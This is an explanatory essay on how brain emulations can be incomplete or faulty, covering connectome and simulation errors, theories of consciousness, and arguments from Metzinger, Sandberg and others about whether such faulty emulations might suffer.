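# Suffering in partial, damaged or malfunctioning brain emulations

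## Brain emulations and how they can go wrong

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to match a brain's components and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that reproduces only the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation could draw on the memory trace itself, or would find that there was none.

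Nobody has yet emulated a mammal's brain. The first such emulations will be incomplete and partly wrong, and many neurological disorders show that a malfunctioning brain can cause terrible suffering. A fault is any difference between the emulation and a healthy original that changes the emulation's activity, such as a missing connection, a wrong parameter or a software error. Faults include deliberate omissions, such as leaving out hormones to save computing time. A partial emulation covers only some regions of a brain, or leaves out the body, senses or outputs.

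### From tissue to running model

Researchers start building an emulation while the animal is alive, by recording the activity of as many neurons as they can. These recordings later help to set the model's parameters and to check what it does. They cover roughly half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and around 1 percent in a mouse. After the animal dies, technicians fix its brain chemically, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. A torn or lost section severs every axon (a neuron's output fibre) that crosses it, so the damage lies in one plane rather than being scattered at random. Gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between neurons, are about 2 nanometres wide and hard to recover from these images.

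Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron from one to the next to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. An axon one millimetre long passes through some 50,000 images, so even a tiny error rate breaks many axons. A split error cuts one neuron into pieces, and the model loses the connections on the detached piece. Such errors tend to leave the network with too few signals. A merge error joins two neurons, giving the model connections that the brain never had. These connections send signals where they don't belong, for instance from touch into a pathway that carries pain.

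People correct these errors by hand, which is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting the local axon of a single mouse pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, takes about 40 hours. In the largest mouse sample, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, proofreaders have finished around 1,700 of some 100,000 neurons; in the largest human sample, they have finished 104 of about 16,000. AI tools are quickly reducing the work (one raised throughput 84-fold on good images), so these proportions may soon rise. Long, fine axons are the hardest to trace, so a badly proofread map of a mammal brain would probably lose its long-distance connections first.

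A connectome is also a long way from a working model. As Patrick Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it gives the number of synapses between two neurons, and leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long it delays a signal and how the neurons themselves behave electrically. The modeller has to supply all that. A common starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold:

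$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $I$ the incoming current, $R$ the membrane's resistance and $\tau$ the time the charge takes to leak away. When $V$ reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and $V$ resets. More detailed models track the ion channels in the membrane or divide the neuron into compartments, and need many times as much computation.

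In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain that shows how little fitting one can get away with. It has more than 127,400 neurons, all with the same parameters, and over 50 million synapses. The weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$w_{ij} = W \, s_j \, n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses in the connectome, $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether neuron $j$ excites or inhibits its targets, and $W$ is one number for the entire brain. The team tuned $W$ so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum. With nothing else fitted, the model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, by Zanichelli and colleagues' account. So wrong parameters don't always wreck a circuit. But this is also a brain that falls silent without input, and the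 tests centred on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming.

Errors in the sign $s_j$ are more worrying than errors in the strength. Modellers usually infer the sign from a prediction of which transmitter the neuron releases, and a wrong prediction can make an inhibitory neuron excitatory in the model. Enough such errors upset the excitation-inhibition balance, the match between inputs that make neurons fire and inputs that stop them. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their model of the fly's visual system depended heavily on correct signs. The other big gap is neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine or serotonin that change how whole populations of neurons respond. Electron microscope images contain very little information about them, and most models omit their effects.

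Tests will miss some of these faults, because quite different sets of parameters can produce the same output. A model might match every existing recording and still go wrong in a state nobody recorded, such as sleep or panic.

Once the parameters are set, the computer advances the model in small time steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and usually updates every neuron and synapse at each step. Running slowly does no harm in itself, because events inside the model happen in the same order even if a simulated second takes an hour. But timing inside the model matters. Steps that are too coarse can change how a model neuron fires, wrong delays stop signals from arriving together, and small discrepancies accumulate until the model behaves in ways the original brain would not have.

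Emulations run on large parallel machines can also lose spikes through a software fault called a race condition. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this fault for a simulator of human-brain size, in which many processor threads deliver spikes at once. If two threads update the same neuron at the same moment, each may read the old value, and whichever writes last erases the other's contribution, so the neuron never receives that spike. Feng and colleagues avoid this by letting only one thread write to any given neuron. They note that collisions are occasional, scattered through memory and dependent on which neurons are firing. Such a bug would therefore delete the most inputs when the network was busiest, and it would be very hard to notice. A hardware memory error can also corrupt part of the model's state, and a failed processor can halt the run, after which the operators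 restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the simulation's complete state.

The last component is the body, which may be real or virtual. The builders of a virtual body have to decide which sensory neurons fire when light or pressure reaches it, and which movements the output neurons produce. Fly researchers long had to guess at much of this because earlier maps left out how the brain interacts with the rest of the body. A map published in *Nature* on 8 June 2026 traced those links, as The Transmitter reported in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. An emulation without eyes or skin undergoes deafferentation, the loss of the input that a brain region normally receives. In a living brain, neurons respond to such a loss with homeostatic plasticity, a slow adjustment that restores their usual activity. A model with fixed synapses can't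 make this adjustment, which may help or harm the emulation. An emulation may also lack muscles or hormones, or receive its sensations too late to act on them.

### The types of fault

A fault's effect on the running network matters more than the stage at which it enters. A torn tissue section and a synapse with the wrong sign are unrelated errors, but both can remove inhibition from the same circuit. The faults below are sorted by effect.

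| Type of fault | Typical causes | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Too little activity or long-range communication | Split axons, strengths set too low, missing regions that keep the brain awake | Regions fall silent or stop influencing one another |
| Excitation without enough inhibition | Wrong signs, lost inhibitory synapses, strengths set too high | Activity grows and spreads |
| Damage in pathways for bodily sensation | Torn sections, local splits and merges | Signals arise without a stimulus, or nothing restrains them |
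| Missing sensory input | No eyes, ears or skin | Sensory regions run on their own activity |
| Small errors everywhere | Coarse time steps, race conditions, crude parameters | Every region works, but badly and out of step with the others |
| Wrong neuromodulator settings | Missing or misjudged chemistry | Whole populations of neurons respond too strongly or too weakly |
| Missing outputs | No muscles, or no link to them | Commands to move have no effect |
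| Missing regions | A partial scan, or a deliberately partial emulation | A fragment runs without its usual partners |
| Interruptions | Crashes, halts, corrupted memory, restarts | Activity stops, jumps back or resumes in a damaged state |

One accident can fit several rows. For example, losing a slab of brainstem would remove arousal, neuromodulators and most of the routes to the muscles at once.

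### Where the work stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly the worm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about 0.00007 percent of a brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, one of whose researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, said scientists estimate that full zebrafish and fruit fly emulations are three to eight years away. It put a human emulation a few decades away.

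In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom dust off its antennae, and eats. Millions of people saw social media posts that called it an upload. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account, is much more modest. The brain is the model by Shiu, who is on the Eon team. The body, which has 87 joints, comes from an existing project called NeuroMechFly. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which the company concedes may be too slow for some behaviours. A handful of output neurons, out of the more than a thousand that descend from a fly's brain, control the direction and speed of walking routines that the body's controllers had already learned from real flies. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects each movement. A second model supplies activity to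 the visual neurons, but it has so little influence on behaviour that Eon Systems calls it "decorative". Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely absent.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, replied with an article titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Its main complaint is that a body already programmed to walk will turn almost any signal into walking, so viewers see the body's software correcting the brain model's errors. On this argument, even a random number generator could look like a fly. A preprint lent the argument some support within weeks. The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a neural network based on the connectome of a nematode worm could also drive a digital fly's body. The foundation rightly wants the model's internal activity compared with that of living flies.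 The same problem affects any attempt to judge an emulation's welfare by watching it, since the body could groom and eat on cue whatever the condition of the brain model.

Some people have already raised concerns about the welfare of simulated brains. In September 2026, after the release of a connectome of the male fly's whole central nervous system, hobbyists made "fly brains" play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious". He noted that most of the demos whose code he could find do not complete a loop from sensation to movement, and that some would work about as well without the connectome. This refutes the claim that flies have been uploaded, but it is weaker evidence that the demos lack experience, because a paralysed person has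 experiences without completing such a loop.

Models at the other end of the scale have enormous numbers of neurons but don't reproduce any individual's wiring. According to a summary by Feng and colleagues, Kuriyama and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex in November 2025, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so no simulation can yet reproduce the wiring of a particular mouse's cortex.

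CerebroSim, which Feng's team described in September 2026, is larger still. It has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses, and it runs on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team used magnetic resonance images to divide the brain into small blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and set the odds of a connection between any two blocks from scans of the brain's white matter. Despite its size, the model contains no data about any person's brain at a finer scale than these blocks, which hold roughly 870,000 neurons each in the cortex. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units. The synapses never change, because the team judged that there was too little evidence to model learning across a whole brain, and their strengths and delays are drawn from normal distributions.

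CerebroSim can discard its synapses and regenerate them from a random seed whenever it needs them. A different seed would change every connection and leave the model exactly as good. No one's memories could survive that change, so CerebroSim is not a copy of anyone. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), requires even a minimal emulation to follow an accurate map of synapses, and CerebroSim has none. Its output also does not match brain scans well, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They ran it in both a normal and an epileptic condition, so people are already deliberately inducing faults in networks of this size.

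### Experience and symptoms

Consciousness here means having experiences at all. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Suffering, also called distress, is conscious experience with negative valence. By this definition, a signal of damage is not suffering by itself. For example, a model fly that turns away from a bitter taste suffers only if the taste feels bad to it.

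Neurologists sort the effects of brain damage into negative symptoms, which are losses of function such as blindness or numbness, and positive symptoms, which are abnormal activity that the damage produces, such as pain or hallucination. The same injury can cause both. A stroke, for example, may leave a patient unable to see one side of the world and, for a while, hallucinating things there. For an emulation, the distinction is a rough first guide to which kinds of damage could cause suffering. It is only rough because losing a function can also be distressing, as when a person is terrified to find that they have gone blind.

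### Whether computation is enough

These failures matter morally only if computational functionalism is true. This is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, whatever material carries it out. If it is false, a malfunctioning emulation may feel nothing.

In 1995, David Chalmers gave perhaps the best-known argument that computer chips could support conscious experience. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experience. If chips can't support experience, then either it vanishes suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, or it fades while the person, with their reasoning intact, keeps insisting that colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that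 the experience stays.

The neuron-replacement argument covers only chips that reproduce everything relevant a neuron does, which a leaky integrate-and-fire unit doesn't. But it doesn't require the original brain to be healthy. If such chips replaced the neurons of someone in severe pain, the same reasoning would imply that the pain remains. So the natural comparison for a faulty emulation is a living brain with the same disturbance, from injury, drugs or disease. The comparison is weaker for faults that no living brain has ever had, such as being reset to the previous day's checkpoint.

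Neuroscience lends the assumption some further support. Anaesthetics, strokes and implanted electrodes all appear to alter experience by altering what neurons do. Global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, explains it by how information becomes available across the whole brain, without reference to what the brain is made of. But all the brains studied were alive, so the evidence can't separate the role of the computation from that of the biology.

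Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, contradicts the assumption. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, a quantity called Φ, so consciousness depends on causation in the hardware. Each transistor in an ordinary processor directly affects only a few others, whether the machine is running a brain model or a spreadsheet. Supporters such as Christof Koch therefore expect a perfect emulation on a conventional computer to feel next to nothing, while a machine whose circuits physically copied the brain's connections might feel a great deal. If they are right, a software fault can change everything an emulation on a conventional computer does without hurting anyone. However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that the theory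 assigns enormous Φ to a plain grid of logic gates that does nothing interesting, and Tononi accepted the result.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, considers conscious computers unlikely, though not impossible, for biological reasons. He argues that a brain's software can't be cleanly separated from its hardware, because what a neuron does depends on its metabolism and constant self-repair. He also traces emotion and the basic feeling of being alive to the brain's predictions about a body it has to keep alive, and a program has no such body. His view casts more doubt on suffering in a program than on, for example, visual experience, because valence is the part of experience he ties most closely to staying alive.

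A functionalist can reply that if metabolism changes the signals neurons send, a more detailed model can include it, and if it doesn't, it has no effect on anything a person says about their pain. Seth's side can answer that a simulated stomach digests nothing, however detailed the model. That is true, but a simulated calculator does add. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like digestion or addition, and no experiment has settled this yet.

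Even if functionalism is true, it remains unclear which computations matter for consciousness. A fairly simple model might be enough if only the pattern of spikes matters, but if the chemistry inside each synapse matters too, every large model running in 2026 omits most of what counts. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as an empirical question that modelling and experiment can answer together, and they leave consciousness out of their report. Such experiments can establish how much detail a model needs to behave like a fly, but not whether the model feels anything.

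## Why a faulty emulation might suffer and why it might feel nothing

If computation is enough for experience, an error-filled emulation of a human brain might feel nothing, like a person in a deep coma, or it might feel what a person with a severe brain injury feels. There are reasonable arguments for both possibilities, and neurologists can test parts of each.

### The argument for silence

The case for expecting no suffering has three premises:

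1. Consciousness needs precise coordination between distant parts of the brain.
2. Most random changes to a brain destroy this coordination.
3. Distress is an organised function in its own right, so random errors rarely produce it even in an emulation that stays conscious.

If all of them hold, a faulty emulation usually feels nothing and seldom feels anything bad.

Coma and general anaesthesia are good evidence that consciousness needs some coordination between neurons, since many neurons keep firing in both while the person feels nothing. But people have vivid experiences in dreams and psychosis, when their thoughts are barely coherent, so the coordination needn't be very precise. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) uses a much weaker criterion, equating sentience with the capacity to sense one's surroundings and requiring neither intelligence nor any representation of a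 self. Taken literally, this would include a thermostat, which suggests that the criterion is too weak.

The claim that most random changes destroy the coordination is less well supported. Brain scans show old, unnoticed strokes in roughly a fifth of healthy older people, and Shiu's fly model worked well with very little fitting. But in 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported testing more than 20 million combinations of parameters in a three-cell model of a circuit that moves part of a lobster's stomach. Only about 2 percent produced a realistic rhythm, so even a circuit that can work with very different settings may fail with most of them.

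Simple arithmetic suggests that small errors in the same direction do more harm than larger random ones. If a neuron has 1,000 excitatory synapses of equal strength, and the model gets each strength wrong by about 30 percent in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by only about $30/\sqrt{1000} \approx 1$ percent. If excitation adds up to 100 units and inhibition, from another 1,000 synapses, adds up to 90, the net input is 10 units. Random errors of this size shift the net input by about 1.3 units, or 13 percent. But if every inhibitory synapse is just 5 percent too weak, the net input rises by 4.5 units, or 45 percent.

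Small independent errors in an emulation may have surprisingly little effect, while one wrong assumption about inhibition could severely disrupt the network. An error that is the same everywhere pushes every region in the same direction, for example towards a seizure, so the result would not be random.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes the best case that distress is an organised function. His *Artificial Suffering* (2021) lists four conditions that any suffering being must meet. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. It must represent some of its states as bad. And it must be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it can't step back from the bad state. Metzinger concludes that a conscious system without a coherent self-model cannot suffer. Brain injuries sometimes remove one of these abilities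 and spare the rest. For example, some people with damage to the insula, a buried part of the cortex, recognise pain but don't mind it.

However, a trigger doesn't have to be organised to set off an organised function. When surgeons pass a current through the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, patients may feel sudden terror, even though the current carries no information about danger. An emulation copies a brain that already contains such circuits, so a fault only has to activate them. We therefore can't assume that random errors are unlikely to cause distress unless they have also wrecked those circuits.

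### The argument for suffering

The opposite case runs as follows:

1. Damaged brains produce positive symptoms as well as negative ones.
2. The systems behind pain and fear are old and redundant, so they survive damage that disables newer functions.
3. A deteriorating brain loses comfort and control before it loses feeling.

On this argument, an emulation that nearly works is likely to be in distress.

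Brain damage can cause pain or hallucinations, but the argument holds only if such symptoms are common. About a third of people who survive a stroke become depressed at some point, although part of that is a reaction to disability. Other strokes go unnoticed, which is evidence against the argument. Doctors mostly see patients with complaints, so clinical experience probably exaggerates how often damage causes suffering.

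Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, notes that pain, panic and the fear of dying appeared millions of years before abstract thought, and in many more species. There is also some evidence that the brain has a backup for fear. The amygdala is central to fear, but in 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that three people who had lost it on both sides of the brain panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. One of them was known for showing no fear of snakes or haunted houses. Pain has less of a backup, since people born without a working version of one type of sodium channel never feel physical pain.

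But these systems' evolutionary age may not protect them in an emulation. After a cardiac arrest, the brainstem often outlasts the cortex because it copes better with a lack of oxygen, but this advantage is irrelevant to a computer model, which needs no oxygen. Software errors affect old and new circuits alike. The brainstem is also small, so a short run of bad tissue sections could remove much of it.

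The claim about comfort and control matters most because it concerns emulations that nearly work. Metzinger gives it some support by naming loss of control and disintegration of the self as two marks of suffering. Pain takes over a person's attention, for example, and people with insomnia can't stop unwanted thoughts. He suggests that the self-model predicts what the organism will do and sense next, and that suffering is typical when those predictions keep failing. Ordinary faults could have this effect. If a virtual body responds late, the emulation's prediction is wrong every time it moves, and an emulation with fixed synapses can't learn to expect the delay.

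Yet people often lose control without feeling discomfort, as when they are drunk. Pilots who run short of oxygen in training often feel fine, or even euphoric, while failing simple tasks, and some people paralysed on one side by a stroke calmly deny that anything is wrong. In all these cases the disturbance also impairs the ability to notice the problem or care about it.

Metzinger's conditions and his marks of suffering can both be met only over a limited range of damage, where the self-model is coherent enough for the system to own its bad states but is failing badly enough to signal danger. If he is right, suffering is most likely at intermediate levels of damage. The argument that a faulty emulation feels nothing would then hold for badly damaged emulations, and the argument that it suffers would hold for some of those that nearly work.

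### Sandberg, Metzinger and the case of Emma

Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known advice on how to act under this uncertainty. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. People should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he preferred to be "better safe than sorry". For an emulated mouse, that might mean giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out its pain system.

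This rule covers how to treat an emulation, not how likely it is to feel anything. It is also ambiguous for a faulty emulation, which differs from its original in the respects that matter here. If an emulated mouse has lost half its inhibitory synapses, the right comparison is a living mouse with the same loss, which would probably be having seizures. Leaving out the pain system could itself cause pain, as loss of input sometimes does in living nervous systems.

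Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce damaged emulations and that people would have a duty to look after them. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reported that he also worried some emulations might have lives not worth experiencing or be unable to express their wishes.

Even a perfect copy of a brain could become mentally ill. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) reason that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that human brains are prone to mental disorder, and that a complete emulation, because it reproduces all the brain's functions, must be prone to it too. They cite figures showing that 21 percent of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020. If the copy is exact, the argument shows that it could become ill, but not how likely that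 is. The likelihood would depend on the emulation's circumstances, and an emulation on a test server might be much lonelier than the people those figures describe.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski name construction flaws as another source of disorder but don't examine them, and they exclude partial emulations. These flaws are probably the greater danger for the first emulations, because nobody expects those copies to be exact.

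In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, Metzinger (2013) predicts that engineering errors would leave the first conscious machines half-blind, half-deaf and clumsy. He compares them to human infants bred for research with cognitive and emotional deficits, and imagines a grant application for such a project, which any decent ethics committee would refuse. If the machines' self-models were tied to the regulation of their own hardware, they would experience failures of regulation as negative emotions, and their makers might not recognise these. In 2021 he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

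A deficit isn't distressing in itself. Many people born blind don't suffer from their blindness. Metzinger's argument therefore depends on the machine having a built-in concern for its own condition. An emulation would inherit that concern from an animal that evolved to stay alive, whereas a robot might lack it, so his warning applies better to emulations than to the robots he mainly had in mind. An emulation of an adult human would also remember having been well.

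This concern for one's own condition may also explain why faults would feel bad more often than good. An animal feels well only while its temperature, oxygen level and many other variables stay within narrow limits, and most random changes push at least one of them out of range. An emulation, though, gets its readings of these variables from a virtual body, and its builders could hold them steady.

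Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, still treats conscious machines as a serious risk, but he thinks the most immediate risk is that people will wrongly believe machines are conscious. The suggestion that hobbyists were torturing a virtual fly may be an early example of this mistake.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) imagine a company that in 2080 builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to the average across their brains. At first her processing is so incoherent that nobody can tell whether she can be conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she reaches states like dreaming or psychosis. By then she plausibly has sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts, in a disjointed stream. Another million years or so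 of trial and error make her coherent. Bradley and Saad count confusion and mental impairment among the ways she suffers.

Averaging parameters is a realistic way to get an incoherent brain. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that several sets of parameters can each make a model neuron behave correctly while their average does not. The dreamlike stage is also plausible, since an emulation under repair would probably pass through partial coherence. It is less clear how bad this stage would be, because psychosis can be terrifying but many dreams are neutral or pleasant.

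### How much suffering is at stake

The expected amount of suffering is a product of five factors:

$$S = N \times T \times p_c \times p_u \times I$$

$N$ is the number of runs and $T$ is the length of each run in simulated time. $p_c$ is the chance that the faulty state is conscious, $p_u$ is the chance that it is unpleasant if conscious, and $I$ is the intensity.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers make 10,000 test runs of one simulated minute each. If each run has a 25 percent chance of being conscious, and a conscious run has a 20 percent chance of being distressing, then on average 5 percent of the runs are distressing. That gives 500 minutes of distress, a little over eight hours. Accounting for intensity would mean multiplying that total by how bad an average minute of distress is.

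Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a figure like 5 percent can mean different things. It could mean that one run in twenty is distressing, or that there is a 5 percent chance that such models can feel at all, in which case every run is distressing. For 10,000 minutes of runs, the expected total is 500 minutes of suffering either way. But in the second case, there is a 95 percent chance of no suffering and a 5 percent chance of 10,000 minutes of it.

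Even for healthy people, it is hard to say how often experience is unpleasant. Metzinger describes small pilot studies he and his colleagues ran at Mainz, in which philosophy students' phones vibrated at random moments and the students reported whether they would like to relive the moment just before. They said yes only about 28 percent of the time. A moment not worth reliving may simply be dull, so the students weren't necessarily suffering the other 72 percent of the time.

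Intensity is even harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. Metzinger proposes counting moments in which a conscious self-model contains a negative state, but a plain count gives agony no more weight than boredom. The factors also vary together, because a fault that makes consciousness less likely may make any remaining experience worse. Multiplying the factors for each type of fault and then adding the results is therefore safer than multiplying overall averages.

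The length of the runs may matter more than their number. Developers will probably stop a run quickly if no neurons are firing or if every neuron is firing at its maximum, since simple software can detect both. Runs that nearly work will continue for longer. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 runs fail in these ways and end after a second, while the other 1,000 continue for an hour. The failed runs total 150 minutes and the others 60,000, so over 99 percent of the simulated time goes to emulations that nearly work. If these are also the most likely to suffer, ordinary engineering would devote most of the running time to the worst states without anyone intending it.

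This inference is plausible, but it depends on how developers work. If an automated search gave every set of parameters the same amount of time, the emulations that nearly work would account for only 10 percent of the total. Engineers may also rerun a failed model many times to find a bug. Emma spends longer in the incoherent stage than in the dreamlike one, although her numbers are invented. Bradley and Saad also allow that most emulations might be destroyed too quickly to suffer everything she does.

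Developers might also end a run if they recognised signs of distress. But Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises the worry that engineering errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and that researchers who couldn't tell what their creations felt would have no reason to stop it.

Slow hardware can limit the total amount of suffering. Bradley and Saad mention a model of the human cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons that ran 600 times slower than the activity it simulated. At that speed, one machine would need nearly seven months to simulate 500 minutes. Emma, however, undergoes about 10 million subjective years of later training in under two calendar years.

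There are few ethical limits on the number of runs. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study in which Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. The team remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations.

### Where the comparison with brain injury is weak

Any estimate of $p_c$ and $p_u$ has to draw on injured or sick brains, which differ from a faulty emulation. A stroke damages a brain that developed normally and worked well until then. Most of the tissue outside the lesion is still healthy, and it often turns the damage into suffering. The terror of suddenly going blind, for instance, depends on a brain that still works well enough for the person to understand what has happened.

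An emulation may have errors everywhere from the moment it starts, leaving no healthy part to react. This makes silence more likely than the experience of stroke patients would suggest. Poisoning, fever and inherited defects in a single type of ion channel are better comparisons because they affect the whole brain. Even an inherited defect is only a rough match, because a brain that grows up with one has years to adjust, while an emulation gets its errors all at once, along with the memories and habits of a brain that never had them.

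Living brains also adapt after an injury. Over weeks and months, healthy regions can take over some lost functions, but adaptation may also cause symptoms. Pain caused by a stroke often begins only weeks or months afterwards. An emulation with fixed synapses would avoid any symptoms that depend on adaptation, but it would never recover. A test run of one simulated minute would be too short for either the symptoms or recovery.

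Doctors also know little about damage that kills quickly. If an injury stops a person's breathing, they die within minutes unless someone puts them on a ventilator. An emulation doesn't need to breathe, so a computer can keep it running for years in a state that no patient has ever survived.

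## Faults that abolish consciousness

Neurologists divide consciousness into wakefulness and awareness. A person in a coma has neither. Their eyes stay closed, nobody can rouse them, and only reflexes remain. People who survive a coma usually open their eyes within weeks, but some still show no sign of awareness, a condition called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (formerly the vegetative state). In the minimally conscious state, signs of awareness come and go. The patient may follow a moving object with their eyes, or obey an instruction one day and not the next. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) estimates that 4,000 to 16,000 people in the UK have unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, and up to three times as many are in the minimally conscious state.

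Doctors diagnose patients as unresponsive from their behaviour, which can mislead. According to *Can she hear me?* (2026), up to a quarter of patients with this diagnosis can follow commands with deliberate brain activity. Many of the others probably feel nothing, although much of their cortex may be intact and active. Those who feel nothing are the closest human comparison for an emulation that runs without experience.

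### Loss of brainstem arousal

The upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause a coma, as Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) explain in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*. In the 1930s, Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrains of cats, and their brains produced large, slow waves like those of sleep. When he cut between the brain and the spinal cord instead, the cats' brains kept cycling between sleep and waking. Later experimenters cut at different levels and traced the effect to the upper pons, just below the midbrain.

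Human strokes point to the same area. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, Boes and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 brainstem injuries that caused comas with 24 that did not. Ten of the 12 included a spot in the upper pons, compared with one of the 24, according to Harvard Medical School's *How Do You Know You Know?* *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the spot's size as about 2 cubic millimetres. Two of the comas came from injuries that missed it, so it can't be the only tissue that matters.

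Nobody knows which neurons there keep a brain awake. Rats fell into comas when researchers injected a toxin around the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells beside this spot. But other researchers have destroyed that nucleus on both sides in studies of taste and breathing and reported no comas. Grady and colleagues also conclude that no single neurotransmitter is indispensable. A modeller therefore can't yet build a minimal arousal system from a short list of cells.

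The corresponding fault in an emulation is a brainstem that is missing or can't send signals to the rest of the brain. Losing a tissue section across the midbrain would sever the same fibres that Bremer cut in his cats, unless software could match up the axons on either side. Some of the cats regained waking rhythms over the following month, but an emulation with fixed synapses would not.

However, an emulation might stay awake without a brainstem. The brainstem keeps the cortex awake partly by releasing neuromodulators, and in a model their effects are parameters. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on slices of living cortex, which have no brainstem. Left alone, a slice alternates between firing and silence, as in deep sleep. When researchers add noradrenaline and a drug that mimics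 acetylcholine, it switches to a pattern like waking. If modellers fit an emulation's neurons to recordings from an awake animal, they may build the effects of those chemicals into the cortex permanently. The emulated cortex could then be stuck awake even without a brainstem.

### Severed long-range connections

Losing the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, doesn't cause a coma, even though in the traditional account the brainstem wakes the cortex through it. Cats were awake and moving within three days of having almost the whole thalamus surgically removed, and rats with similar damage slept and woke normally. Strokes confined to the thalamus don't significantly reduce arousal in people either, according to He and colleagues. An emulation without a thalamus might therefore be awake, though Grady and colleagues think the thalamus's links with the cortex are important for what a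 person is conscious of.

Widespread disconnection is more serious. *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) cites a finding that comatose patients had about 20 percent fewer connections from the upper brainstem to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain. Among the patients it studied, damage to a tract linking the thalamus with the prefrontal cortex correlated strongly with worse scores on a standard test of responsiveness. These patients also had damage in many other tracts, so the correlation doesn't show that damage to this one caused the low scores.

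Sleep is better evidence that communication between regions matters, because it leaves the wiring intact. Destexhe and colleagues describe recordings in which the auditory cortex responded to music almost as strongly in deep sleep as in waking, while later responses beyond that region grew weaker. A magnetic pulse to the cortex gives a similar result. In an awake person the pulse sets off a series of responses in distant regions, while in sleep the first response is stronger but fades without spreading.

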